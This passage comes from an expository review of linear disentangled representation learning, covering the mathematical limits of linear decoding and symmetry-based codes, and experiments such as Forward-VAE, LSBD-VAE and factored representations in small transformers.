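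The averaging lemma also fails. For example, a two-valued nuisance might move one object's code between 0 and 4 on a line and another's between 1 and 2. A threshold of 1.75 separates their centres, 2 and 1.5, but no threshold separates 0 and 4 from 1 and 2. In a disentangled representation, a decoder can avoid this problem by giving the nuisance subspace a weight of zero. Because there are no matrices to average, finding that subspace takes another method, such as subtracting the codes of pairs of states that differ only in the nuisance. Every such difference lies in the nuisance subspace, so the differences from enough pairs span all the directions to remove.

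Whether a linear decoder can read a factor now depends on where the encoder puts the factor's values. If the vector for one column lies inside a triangle formed by three others, no linear decoder can single that column out. If a linear decoder can read all 256 divisions of the eight columns into two classes, the action must be linear once the origin is moved to the centre of the eight vectors. This is because, by Radon's theorem, the vectors must be affinely independent, which means that they span seven dimensions around their centre. Any rearrangement of such vectors extends to a matrix, and a step right is a rearrangement. The converse is false, since the two-coordinate circle code has a linear action but a linear decoder can read only 58 of the divisions from it.

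### A code with no split

A four-coordinate example shows what happens without separate subspaces. Let t be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let θ be an angle that is independent of t and equally likely to take any value. The code is

z = (t·cos θ, t·sin θ, cos θ, sin θ).

The task is to read t, and θ is the nuisance. No information is missing. The last two coordinates give θ, and t = z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, because that sum equals t(cos²θ + sin²θ).

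| t | θ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 180° | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Rotation and flipping t both act linearly here. Increasing θ rotates the first and last pairs of coordinates by the same angle, and flipping t multiplies the first pair by −1. But the factors are not separated, because both changes act on the first pair and no subspace responds to t alone. The definition of a linear disentangled representation therefore excludes this code, just as it excludes the product ab in the exclusive-or example.

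The codes for each class, t = +1 and t = −1, average to zero over all angles. As with the two circles, a linear decoder therefore does no better than a constant guess when scored by squared error or by the probabilities it assigns. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for deleting factors from representations, proves that this holds for every convex loss when the classes have the same average vector. A convex loss averaged over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, and a linear decoder's average score is its score for the average vector. If the classes share that vector, the decoder does no better than one that receives the same vector every time.

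Accuracy is not a convex loss, and a decoder can raise it by exploiting a difference in spread between the classes. The sum z₁ + z₃ equals 2cos θ when t = +1 and is always zero when t = −1. A decoder that answers +1 whenever this sum is positive gets every −1 case and half of the +1 cases right, for an accuracy of 75%. No threshold on a weighted sum does better. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that equal class averages also do not guarantee an AUROC of 50%, where AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. In this example, the AUROC is 50% for every weighted sum, because a half-turn of θ reverses the sum's sign.

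Deleting the last two coordinates removes all information about t, even though they contain only θ. The remaining two coordinates give a point on the unit circle, at angle θ if t = +1 and on the opposite side if t = −1. Since θ is uniform, every point on the circle is equally likely in both cases, so no decoder can recover t. Neither pair of coordinates alone carries any information about t, because t determines only how the two pairs relate to each other.

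No other linear projection helps. If a linear map gives the same output for every θ, that output must equal its output for the average code. The average code is zero, so the output is zero too, and a linear map can remove θ completely only by mapping every code to zero. In the disentangled code (t, cos θ, sin θ), by contrast, deleting the last two coordinates removes θ and leaves t unchanged.

### Information that a decoder can use

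Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, does not distinguish these two codes. Each contains one bit about t. In general, an invertible map preserves mutual information, however hard it makes the information to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that also depends on the decoder. Choose a family V of decoders that output probabilities, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average value of −log p that any decoder in V can achieve, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct value of Y after seeing X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average when the decoder sees nothing. The usable information is

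I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The definition requires V to include decoders that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, it gives the variance that a linear regression explains.

For the example, with logarithms to base 2, the values in bits are:

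| Decoder family | Original code z | Disentangled code (t, cos θ, sin θ) | z without its last two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decoders | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with products of coordinates | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Converting z into the disentangled code raises the linearly usable information from zero to one bit, and converting it back returns the linearly usable information to zero. Mutual information can't rise this way, because processing a message can't add to what it reveals about something else. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, but a language model can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to neural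 networks, where a highly non-linear code can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information.

Information that one family of decoders can't use may be available to another. Xu and colleagues tested this on three fairness datasets. They trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to extract it with other families. The other families usually extracted more information about the attribute than the family used in training.

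A linear classifier with more than two classes can reveal a factor that no linear decoder can predict, because picking the class with the largest linear score is a non-linear step. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that the predictions of such a classifier can reveal the factor completely. The code z is an example. Suppose a classifier computes four linear scores, z₁ + z₃, −z₁ − z₃, z₁ − z₃ and z₃ − z₁, and picks the class with the largest. If t = +1, the last two scores are zero and one of the first two is positive. If t = −1, the first two scores are zero and one of the last two is positive. The chosen class therefore reveals t at every angle except 90° and 270°, where all four scores are zero.

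### What a non-linear decoder recovers and what it costs

An obvious reply is that later stages of a network or a brain are themselves non-linear, so they can read what a linear decoder can't. For this example the reply is a good one. Consider a network with eight hidden units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units can compute an absolute value, so eight are enough to compute

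|z₁ + z₃| − |z₁ − z₃| + |z₂ + z₄| − |z₂ − z₄| = 2t(|cos θ| + |sin θ|).

The result is at least 2 when t = +1 and at most −2 when t = −1, so its sign gives t at every angle. But a non-linear decoder can't recover t once the last two coordinates are deleted. To remove θ without losing t, a system would have to compute t first and then discard the rest.

The price of non-linear reading grows with the number of coordinates. A linear decoder for 1,000 coordinates has 1,001 weights, including the constant. Adding all squares and products of pairs raises the number to 501,501. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an estimate of usable information from n examples can be from the true value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

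4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/n),

where R measures how well the decoder family can fit random noise and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. Richer families have a larger R and need more examples for the same guarantee. This is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a richer decoder needs more data on every task. If the code already suits a linear decoder, though, there is no reason to pay for the richer one.

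A decoder also needs enough capacity for the code it reads. Products of pairs are enough for z, but a factor that depends on the signs of ten coordinates at once may need products of ten. For an encrypted code, the right decoder exists but may take too much computation to find or run.

A non-linear decoder also makes it uncertain how much of the computation the decoder itself does. A sufficiently powerful network can name the object in a photograph from the raw pixels, so its success on a representation does not show that the encoder made the object easier to identify. As the decoder family grows, usable information approaches mutual information, which is the same for the pixels and for every invertible encoding of them. A linear decoder only computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, so if it succeeds, the encoder must have put the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

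### Rotations that do not commute

In the cases so far, the split was missing because of the encoder, but sometimes the structure of the world makes it impossible. For example, an arrow pointing along the z axis ends up pointing along the negative y axis if it is turned by 90° about the x axis and then by 90° about the y axis. If the same turns are made in the opposite order, it ends up pointing along the positive x axis.

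The order of rotations about the three axes affects the final orientation, so they can't each have a separate subspace. If x-rotations changed only one subspace and y-rotations only another, their effects on the code would be the same in either order. By equivariance, the encoder would then give two different orientations the same code. The argument also holds for non-linear actions. Higgins and colleagues conclude that a disentangled representation must keep all three kinds of rotation in one subspace. Orientation as a whole can still be separate from colour.

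Even without this split, a projection can remove rotations about a single axis. We can describe an object's orientation by the 3×3 matrix R that converts directions fixed to the object into directions in the room. A rotation g of the object changes R to gR, so the nine entries of R form a code with a linear action. Rotations about the vertical axis change only the top two rows, so a projection that keeps the bottom row removes these rotations and preserves the object's tilt. But rotations about either horizontal axis change the bottom row, so no further split separates these two kinds of rotation.

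### Images with symmetries

Images that look the same after a transformation cause a different problem. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) explain it with three-pixel images in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*. A shift moves each pixel's value one place along, and the last value wraps around to the front. Most images have three shifted versions. The code they ask for has a pose part that records only how far the image has shifted and an identity part that records everything else. Since the pose part must contain no information about identity, every image should use the same three pose vectors.

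The pose part of the code should change with every shift, but the all-black image (0, 0, 0) makes this impossible. All its shifts are the same image, so they all have the same code. The same problem arises for any image with three equal pixels.

The theorem extends the result to every finite group of transformations acting on the space of all possible images, provided that the encoder is continuous. If an image has no symmetry, a group of K transformations produces K versions of it, which must have K different pose vectors. Every other image must have one of the same K vectors. When the original image fades gradually into a transformed copy, every mixture along the way is also a possible image, so its pose vector must be one of the K. The pose vector therefore has to jump from one value to another at some point in the fade, which is impossible if the encoder is continuous.

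This result requires the pose part to contain no identity information. The 2018 definition requires this only if changes of identity are among the subgroups. If shifts are the only subgroup, a code for three-pixel images can satisfy the definition with one coordinate for average brightness and two for the image's component in the plane perpendicular to the brightness axis. A shift leaves brightness unchanged and rotates the plane by 120°. The code is linear, continuous and invertible, but the plane mixes position with most of the image's content. Projecting out the plane to remove position leaves only brightness, so the images (3, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) become indistinguishable even though neither is a shift of the other.

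The theorem also covers images that no camera would produce, such as half-faded mixtures and random static. A continuous function can take any chosen values on a finite set of distinct images, so the theorem does not rule out a network that disentangles a particular dataset. Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how hard an approximate solution would be. They use an equilateral triangle to argue that the difficulty is common in practice.

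Rotating an equilateral triangle by 120° leaves its image unchanged. If one corner has a tiny dot, the rotation moves the dot to another corner and produces an almost identical image. The pose part of the representation must still give the two images clearly different vectors, because one is a 120° rotation of the other. As the dot shrinks, the images become arbitrarily similar, but their pose vectors stay a fixed distance apart. The encoder is therefore discontinuous at the plain triangle, and at every other symmetric image for the same reason.

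If the encoder is differentiable at the triangle, its identity part also cannot distinguish, to first order, some nearby images that are not rotations of each other. Adding a dot to the top corner or to the left corner gives rotated versions of the same image, so both dots must change the identity part in the same way. To first order, two half-strength dots change it by the average of those two changes, which is the same change. But an image with two faint dots is not a rotation of an image with one dark dot. This argument may not apply to networks with hidden units like the eight above, because they have kinks where they are not differentiable.

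In *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers*, Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) keep the two parts separate but allow an image to have several poses. For the plain triangle, the pose part is a set of three rotations 120° apart, and turning the image turns the whole set. Their network outputs a fixed number of rotations and learns from pairs of images with a known rotation between them. A penalty on the distances between the rotations keeps the set as small as possible. On test images that included cubes, other solids and rings of up to five arrows, the method produced better representations than methods that assign each image a single pose.

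Dropping the pose part still removes orientation from such a code, but a linear decoder can no longer read orientation from a single vector. The jump remains even in the ideal case, because adding even the faintest dot to a plain triangle reduces its number of poses from three to one.

### What happened when networks tried to separate pose from shape

Bouchacourt and colleagues also trained three types of variational autoencoder, including CCI-VAE, on handwritten digits in ten orientations, 36° apart. When the data contained only the digit 4, all three mostly succeeded in isolating rotation, so that changing one coordinate of the code rotated the reconstructed digit. All three failed when trained on all ten digits, as rotating a digit changed many coordinates and the changes did not fit into any low-dimensional subspace.

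They then made the task easier by giving a second autoencoder pairs of images with a known rotation between them. A fixed matrix rotated the first two coordinates of the code by the corresponding angle and left the others unchanged, and the decoder had to reconstruct the rotated image from the result. This worked for only some digits. On 2,000 random shapes, each made by joining five points with straight lines, the network often replaced the input shape with a stereotyped one. The researchers found similar failures when they used shifts instead of rotations. They could not rule out that a larger network with more training would succeed, so the experiments show that the problem is difficult for these networks but not that the theorem explains each failure.

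### Matrices that act on the whole representation

Their alternative uses a separate matrix for each kind of transformation, and that matrix can change every coordinate. For a cycle of K transformations, they divide the code into blocks of K coordinates. The matrix for one step, which they call the shift operator, moves each value one place along its block and wraps the last value around to the first place.

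The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, explains why the shift operator suits images better. An invertible linear encoder can convert one linear action of a finite group into another only if the traces match for every transformation. A transformation that moves every pixel has only zeros on its diagonal, so its trace is zero, as is the shift operator's. In a code with 800 coordinates, a matrix that turns only two of them by 36° has a trace of about 799.6, so no invertible linear encoder can convert the image rotation into that matrix. In the experiments, a linear autoencoder learned to rotate shapes with the shift operator and failed with the two-coordinate matrix. A model that applied one operator after another, with a linear layer in between, also handled 25 shifts in two directions combined with four rotations.

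Each change still acts linearly in this approach, so a matrix can predict its effect and undo it. However, there is no separate pose subspace that a projection could discard without losing information about shape. With 800 coordinates and ten rotations, the subspace that rotation leaves fixed has only 80 dimensions, one for the sum of each block. A projection that removes rotation must discard the other 720 dimensions, along with the shape information they contain.

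A system can instead find the pose and undo it. Rotating both pairs of z back by θ gives (t, 0, 1, 0), from which a linear decoder can read t. Each rotation is linear, but its angle depends on the input, so the whole procedure is non-linear. Its first output coordinate is z₁z₃ + z₂z₄.

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) tried this on digits against random checkerboard backgrounds. They trained a linear encoder and a small non-linear classifier on five of ten possible rotations, then tested them on all ten. To find the pose of a new digit, they applied every candidate rotation to it and compared the results with reference digits whose rotations they knew.

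| Method | Accuracy on rotations seen in training | Accuracy on unseen rotations |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 74–79% | 25–32% |
| Fixed shift operator, true angle given | about 96% | about 96% |
| Fixed shift operator, angle inferred | about 87% | about 86% |

The gap between the last two rows is the accuracy lost by having to infer the pose, and it depends on the size of the reference set. With 100 reference digits, the method found the correct angle 54% of the time and the correct digit 76% of the time. With 2,000, the figures rose to 72% and 87%.

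Networks that learned the operator from data did about as well on rotations but worse on large horizontal shifts. At the largest shift, 14 pixels, accuracy was 72% when the shift was inferred and still only 84% when the true shift was given, so part of the loss came from the learned operator. Dinh and Deny note that no theory yet guarantees that a learned operator stays equivariant outside its training range, and that nobody has shown that such methods work on unfamiliar transformations in large, complex datasets.

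## Experiments with networks trained on small artificial worlds

When researchers build an artificial world, they choose its factors and know what every transformation does, so they can work out the ideal code in advance and compare it with the code a network learns. This is rarely possible with photographs, because nobody has a full list of their factors. However, a result from a world with one moving disc may not carry over to a richer world.

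### Why still images are not enough

The 2018 definition did not include a training method. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proposed one in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* and proved that still images cannot determine how a world's transformations act. For example, an object could step through the colours in the order red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds could produce the same set of pictures, so the pictures don't show what a colour step does.

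The eight colours in the grid world could be arranged around the hue circle in 7! = 5,040 different orders, and every order produces the same 512 images. If a network places the colours at equal distances around a circle, a single matrix can move every colour to the next one for only 4 of these orders.

The training set therefore has to contain transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image, although strong assumptions can sometimes replace them. *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* (Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri, 2026) lists methods that learn from still images alone. One needs the true distances between states, another needs the length of each cycle, and a third assumes that all the transformations commute.

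### Learning the matrices from transitions

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used Flatland, a world in which one disc moves left, right, up or down on a square canvas that wraps around like the grid world. They prove that a linear disentangled code for this world needs four coordinates, whereas a non-linear one needs only two. On a single coordinate, the only linear action is multiplication by a real number λ. If N steps right return the disc to its start, then λ^N = 1, so λ is either 1 or −1 and the code can distinguish at most two columns. Horizontal and vertical movement therefore each need a plane, which makes four coordinates in total.

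A CCI-VAE with two coordinates, trained on still images, learned a non-linear disentangled code in which the coordinates represented the disc's position, as in the 2018 experiment. A separate network then learned from transitions how each move changes the coordinates, including the jump at the edges. With four coordinates, CCI-VAE used two for position and ignored the others, so it did not find the linear code by itself.

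For the linear code they built Forward-VAE. It is a variational autoencoder, which means that an encoder turns each image into a small cloud of vectors, a decoder rebuilds the image from a vector in the cloud, and training keeps the clouds close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. Forward-VAE also has a trainable matrix A(a) for each action a. If z is the vector before the action and z′ the vector after it, training minimises

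L = L_reconstruction + γ·L_KL + |A(a)·z − z′|².

The first term measures errors in the rebuilt image, the second is the penalty on the clouds, with a weight γ that changes during training, and the third measures how badly the matrix predicts the next vector. For a horizontal move, the matrix has the form

```
[ ·  ·  0  0 ]
[ ·  ·  0  0 ]
[ 0  0  1  0 ]
[ 0  0  0  1 ]
```

where the dots are the entries that training can change. Vertical moves have their trainable entries in the other block. The learned matrices came very close to the ideal rotations, with a mean squared difference of about 0.0001.

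Forward-VAE learned the angles of rotation, but the split between horizontal and vertical was part of its design. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues allowed training to change all sixteen entries, each action was still linear, but changing a single coordinate no longer moved the disc in only one direction. They classify this code as not disentangled. But the 2018 definition doesn't require subspaces to line up with coordinates, so the code may have been linear disentangled in a tilted coordinate system, or it may have mixed the factors, as the x + c code does. Changing one coordinate at a time doesn't distinguish these cases.

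### Comparing linear and non-linear codes on a later task

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested whether a linear code makes a later task easier. The task was to work out which of the four actions had occurred from the vectors before and after it. They compared four codes:

- the linear disentangled code from Forward-VAE, with four coordinates;
- the non-linear disentangled code from CCI-VAE, with two coordinates;
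- a CCI-VAE code with four coordinates, to check whether size alone made a difference;
- an ordinary autoencoder's code with two coordinates, which was not disentangled.

The decoder was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests such as "Is coordinate 3 above 0.2?", and the maximum depth limits how many tests it can apply before making a prediction. The researchers varied this limit and measured accuracy on held-out data, with datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 transitions.

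| Transitions | Depth of the trees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Enough that more depth doesn't help | Non-linear disentangled code best |
| 10,000 | Restricted | Linear disentangled code best |
| 10,000 | Enough | All codes reach about 100% |

The linear code therefore helped when the decoder was simple, and the non-linear disentangled code helped when data were scarce. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the results preliminary. They describe the advantage as "not very substantial" and attribute its small size to the simplicity of the task.

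The experiment uses a random forest, which is not linear, so it does not test the claim about linear decoders. A random forest separates classes with a series of thresholds on single coordinates, which gives an advantage to codes whose coordinates line up with the factors.

If each action is equally likely to occur at any position, a linear decoder would fail at this task with every possible code. An action only rearranges the positions, so the disc is equally likely to be anywhere both before and after it. The average vector before the move is therefore the same for all four actions, and so is the average vector after it. By the *LEACE* result, a linear decoder then does no better than a constant guess under any convex loss.

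### Searching standard models for a linear code

A network might contain a linear disentangled code that is hard to notice because its planes are tilted relative to the coordinate axes. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, searched for such codes in six standard variational autoencoders trained on Flatland, each with four latent coordinates. For each action, they fitted a rotation matrix and a change of coordinates that together predicted the latent vector after the action from the one before it. This fit could find a suitable plane at any tilt, if one existed.

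Forward-VAE's prediction error was about 5% of the typical distance between two vectors, compared with 16% to 61% for the six standard models. One step should turn the plane by 0.924 radians, or about 53°. Forward-VAE's angle was off by 0.009 radians on average. Some standard models also came fairly close on average, but the standard deviation of their angles across the three training runs was as high as 0.37 radians.

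They also introduced an independence score, which in Flatland compares how horizontal and vertical moves change a vector. The score is 1 minus the largest absolute cosine between a horizontal and a vertical change, so it is 1 when the two are always at right angles. Forward-VAE scored 0.93, and the standard models scored between 0.29 and 0.81. The score measures orthogonality, which the definition doesn't require, and it doesn't measure linearity. A code that stores the column and row numbers also scores 1, although its moves don't act as matrices. The prediction errors are therefore better evidence that the standard models lacked a linear action.

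### A measure based on undoing each transformation

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, devised a measure that follows the definition more closely. If an encoder is equivariant, applying the inverse matrix to the code of a transformed image should give the code of the original image. Their measure undoes every transformation in this way and checks how far apart the results are. For factors that go around a circle, the calculation has five steps:

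1. Encode every combination of factor values.
2. Choose one factor. For each setting of the other factors, subtract the average vector over all values of the chosen one. This leaves only the variation that the chosen factor causes.
3. Find the two directions along which these vectors vary most, and project the vectors onto that plane.
4. Rotate each projected vector backwards by ω times the known angle of its transformation, and compute the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Try whole numbers for ω, such as −10 to 10, and keep the lowest value.
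5. Repeat for the other factors and average the results.

The ideal grid-world code scores 0. Column x lies at an angle of 45° times x, so rotating each column back by its own angle brings them all to the same point. In the mixed code, the first pair of coordinates lies at 45° times (x + c). Rotating back by 45° times x leaves an angle that depends on the colour, so the points remain spread around the whole circle.

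A code can also score badly when its factors are perfectly separate. In CCI-VAE, the eight columns lay at roughly equal intervals along a line. If the intervals were exactly equal and the vectors were scaled to an average squared length of 1, the column's score would be about 0.67, even though a projection could remove the column and a weighted sum could recover its number. A bad score therefore does not distinguish mixed factors from separate factors that change non-linearly. The published scores use a different scale, on which some exceed 1.

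Tonnaer and colleagues tested eight standard models on five image datasets. They also tested their own model, LSBD-VAE. Its designers must specify the factors, represent each cyclic factor as a circle, and provide the matrices that rotate that circle. The encoder learns from pairs or larger batches of images labeled with the transformations between them.

| Images | Cyclic factors | Best standard model | LSBD-VAE, no labels | LSBD-VAE, fully labeled |
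|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | Column, row | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Arrow | Colour, rotation | 1.01 | 1.63 | 0.00 |
| One airplane | Colour, rotation | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| 626 airplane models | Rotation | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 100 photographed objects | Rotation | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

None of the standard models scored well on any dataset. Without labels, LSBD-VAE did no better, even though its code already had the right circular shape. This agrees with the proof about still images, because a circular code has room for the columns but doesn't determine their order.

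The standard models did not always mix the factors. On the arrow images, an ordinary variational autoencoder scored 0.96 out of 1 for modularity, so each coordinate carried information mostly about one factor. It still scored 1.32 on the new measure, where 0 is best. Colour and rotation were largely separate in its coordinates but did not change as the definition requires.

LSBD-VAE needed only some of the labels. On the square images, 512 labeled pairs, covering a quarter of the 4,096 images, were enough for a score of 0.00. Random walks of known moves also worked well, with scores of 0.005 for the square and 0.016 for the arrow.

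Forward-VAE scored 0.012 on Flatland, which confirms the original result, but Tonnaer and colleagues could not get reasonable results from it on their own datasets. A method's success in Flatland is therefore weak evidence that it will work in other worlds, even those with two cyclic factors.

### Learning without action labels

A video shows an object before and after a change but usually doesn't say which change occurred. Painter and colleagues therefore built RGrVAE, which infers the action. A small network receives both images and assigns a probability to each matrix in a trainable set. The method draws one matrix at random according to these probabilities, applies it to the first vector z and obtains a prediction ẑ for the second vector z′. The reward is

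|z − z′|² − |ẑ − z′|²,

which is positive if the matrix has moved the vector closer to its target. Training makes choices with a high reward more likely and also improves the matrices themselves.

In Flatland, RGrVAE reached an independence score of 0.96 without action labels. When the set contained more matrices than the world had actions, the network learned to use close to one matrix per action and rarely used the rest. Random pixel noise did not slow training, but photographs in the background increased the number of passes through the data needed to reach an estimated independence of 0.95 from 176 to about 919. Results gradually worsened as more actions separated the two images. In Flatland, the researchers assigned each rotation matrix to a pair of coordinates, so the method discovered which action had occurred but not how to split the space.

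Painter and colleagues then trained RGrVAE on dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes, with four factors: horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation. RGrVAE's independence score was 0.985, compared with 0.879 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. The rotation in the data had ten steps, but the network learned a cycle of four. They attribute this to the square and the oval, which look the same after certain rotations. Symmetry also caused problems for networks trained to separate pose from shape, as in the experiments on rotated digits.

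### Discovering the split

Dang-Nhu and colleagues tried to find out which actions belong together, a problem that Forward-VAE had avoided by design. They first trained an encoder with an unconstrained matrix for each action. The actions are then linear on the resulting code, but the code may mix the factors. They then grouped the actions by comparing matrices. In the grid world, a step left has the same effect as a step right followed by two steps left, so the matrix for "left" equals the matrix for "right" multiplied by the square of the matrix for "left". No such equation connects a step right with a colour step. The method puts two actions in the same subgroup if the vectors they produce satisfy an equation of this kind, up to a small error.

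In the last step, they train a new encoder in which each coordinate belongs to one subgroup and each action can change only its own subgroup's coordinates. The network learns these assignments. They must be definite by the end of training, but when the researchers pushed for this from the start, the network settled on random ones, so they increased the pressure gradually.

They prove that the grouping is correct if the training data contain every transition, training reaches its best possible solution and three assumptions hold:

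- Different states never look the same.
- Every action changes only one factor.
- The available actions are rich enough to reveal which ones belong together, for example because each has an inverse among them.

The assumption about single factors excludes an agent whose only moves are diagonal. The last assumption is necessary because transitions alone can't always distinguish one structure from another. For example, an agent that can jump two or three cells around a ring of six experiences the same transitions as an agent on a two-by-three grid that wraps around, since a cycle of six splits into cycles of two and three. The method always chooses the grid. In tests on three environments with different group structures, it did better than earlier methods.

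Other methods obtain the split in different ways. According to Dang-Nhu and colleagues, the method in *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) penalises matrices that change many coordinates. When Tonnaer and colleagues applied it to the arrow images, it learned rotation but not colour. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) uses a researcher-supplied list of the coordinates that each action must leave unchanged. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) avoids such a list by learning which coordinates a transformation changes while learning the transformation's effect. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) works out which sets of actions lead to a disentangled code and trains a variational autoencoder on pairs of actions and measurements.

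*MIRROR* (2026) uses recorded robot data rather than a small artificial world, but its method requires the group to be specified in advance. It encodes the robot's observations and actions, applies fixed matrices from the group, and trains the encoders so that the transformed records resemble real ones to a second network trained to distinguish them. Further penalties enforce the rules of a group, such as the existence of inverses.

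All these methods need transformations that form a group, so they don't cover worlds with obstacles, such as the grid with a wall. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that moves still behave regularly away from an obstacle. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026) tries to handle such worlds with groupoids, which are like groups except that only some pairs of transformations can be combined.

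### Reading an object's identity with a linear decoder

*Equivariance by Contrast* (Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge, 2025) provides the most direct test of a linear decoder on a learned code on which transformations act linearly. Each training batch contains pairs of images that show different objects before and after the same unknown transformation, such as a particular shift and rotation. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and least squares finds the matrix that best maps the vectors before the transformation to the vectors after it. The method then applies this matrix to the vector of another image and trains the encoder so that the result lies closer to the vector of the correct transformed image than to those of thousands of other images.

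The matrix must leave some coordinates unchanged. These form an invariant subspace, which should contain the object's identity, or "content", while the other coordinates contain its position and orientation. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression to identify the content from the invariant subspace. The 2022 claim by Higgins and colleagues applies here, with position and orientation as the nuisance information.

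On synthetic data, the decoder identified the content correctly in 98.5% to 99.2% of cases, depending on the group. On pictures of shapes, the results were mixed:

| Method | Correct transformed image among the five nearest, out of 20,000 | Content read by linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariance by Contrast | 99.9% | 74% |
| Standard contrastive learning, no matrices | 0.4% | 99.97% |

The standard method discards position and orientation, and its code is nearly perfect for identifying content. The equivariant code predicts transformations almost perfectly, but a linear decoder misidentifies the content in about a quarter of cases. When Schmidt and colleagues varied the number of shapes, sizes and transformations, content accuracy fell from around 80% to around 20% in some settings.

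This result is consistent with the proofs. A linear action restricts how the code changes when the object moves, but it leaves the invariant coordinates unchanged, so it doesn't restrict how the objects are arranged along those coordinates. The guarantee about single values doesn't apply either, because no shift or rotation turns one shape into another.

### Transformers with five hidden processes

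The methods so far train a network specifically to produce a linear disentangled code. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied whether separate subspaces also appear in ordinary training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the next token in a sequence.

Five hidden processes generated the sequences. At each step, three of them each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols corresponded to a single token, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The network received only the token's number, such as 347, with no indication that it stood for five symbols.

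To predict the next token, the network has to estimate the current state of each process from the tokens so far. For a process with three states, the estimate consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it varies in only two dimensions. The estimates for the two processes with four symbols also vary in two dimensions, although their states are not ordinary probabilities. Shai and colleagues call such an estimate a predictive vector and compare two ways of storing all five vectors.

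A factored code stores the five estimates side by side, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint code stores an estimate for every combination of states. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and one constraint leaves 242 dimensions. Ten of these each concern a single process, and the other 232 concern two or more.

If the processes are independent given the tokens, the joint estimate is the product of the separate ones, so the factored code loses no information, but a linear decoder can't compute some quantities from it that it could compute from the joint code. Suppose there are two processes, each in state A or B, and the probabilities of A are p and q. The probability that both are in the same state is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A linear decoder can compute this from the joint code but not from p and q alone, for the same reason that it can't tell whether two factors match in a disentangled code.

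These factors are predictive states, not symmetry groups. Each new token updates a predictive vector by multiplying it by a matrix and rescaling the result, which generally can't be undone. The definition of a linear disentangled representation requires reversible transformations, so it doesn't apply here. The experiment tests whether the factors occupy separate subspaces, whether those subspaces are orthogonal, and whether a linear decoder can read each factor.

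The main transformer had four layers and 120 coordinates. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variance in its activations. After training, 11 were enough. The ideal factored code would need 10, and the ideal joint code about 135. A larger transformer with 480 coordinates had ample room for the joint code but still learned the factored one. Linear regression recovered all five predictive vectors from the activations with high accuracy.

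Shai and colleagues located each process's subspace by varying its symbols while holding those of the other four processes fixed. The five processes separately needed a total of 14 dimensions, while their combined data needed 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. Because two lines 10° apart also span two dimensions, this count can't show that the subspaces are at right angles, so the researchers also used a measure based on the angles between them. The overlap between each process's two main directions and those of the others fell sharply during training and ended close to zero. Projecting the activations onto a process's two main directions preserved most of the structure of its predictive vectors.

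The factored structure was already present in the network's first step, which assigns a vector to each token. These vectors varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to store the five symbols separately (two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four).

The network again used about 10 dimensions in another experiment where the processes were not independent but formed a chain, with the symbols of earlier processes influencing the behaviour of later ones. Each estimate could still be updated separately once the tokens were known. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time, showed a weaker effect. One with 32 coordinates used about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 used about 16.

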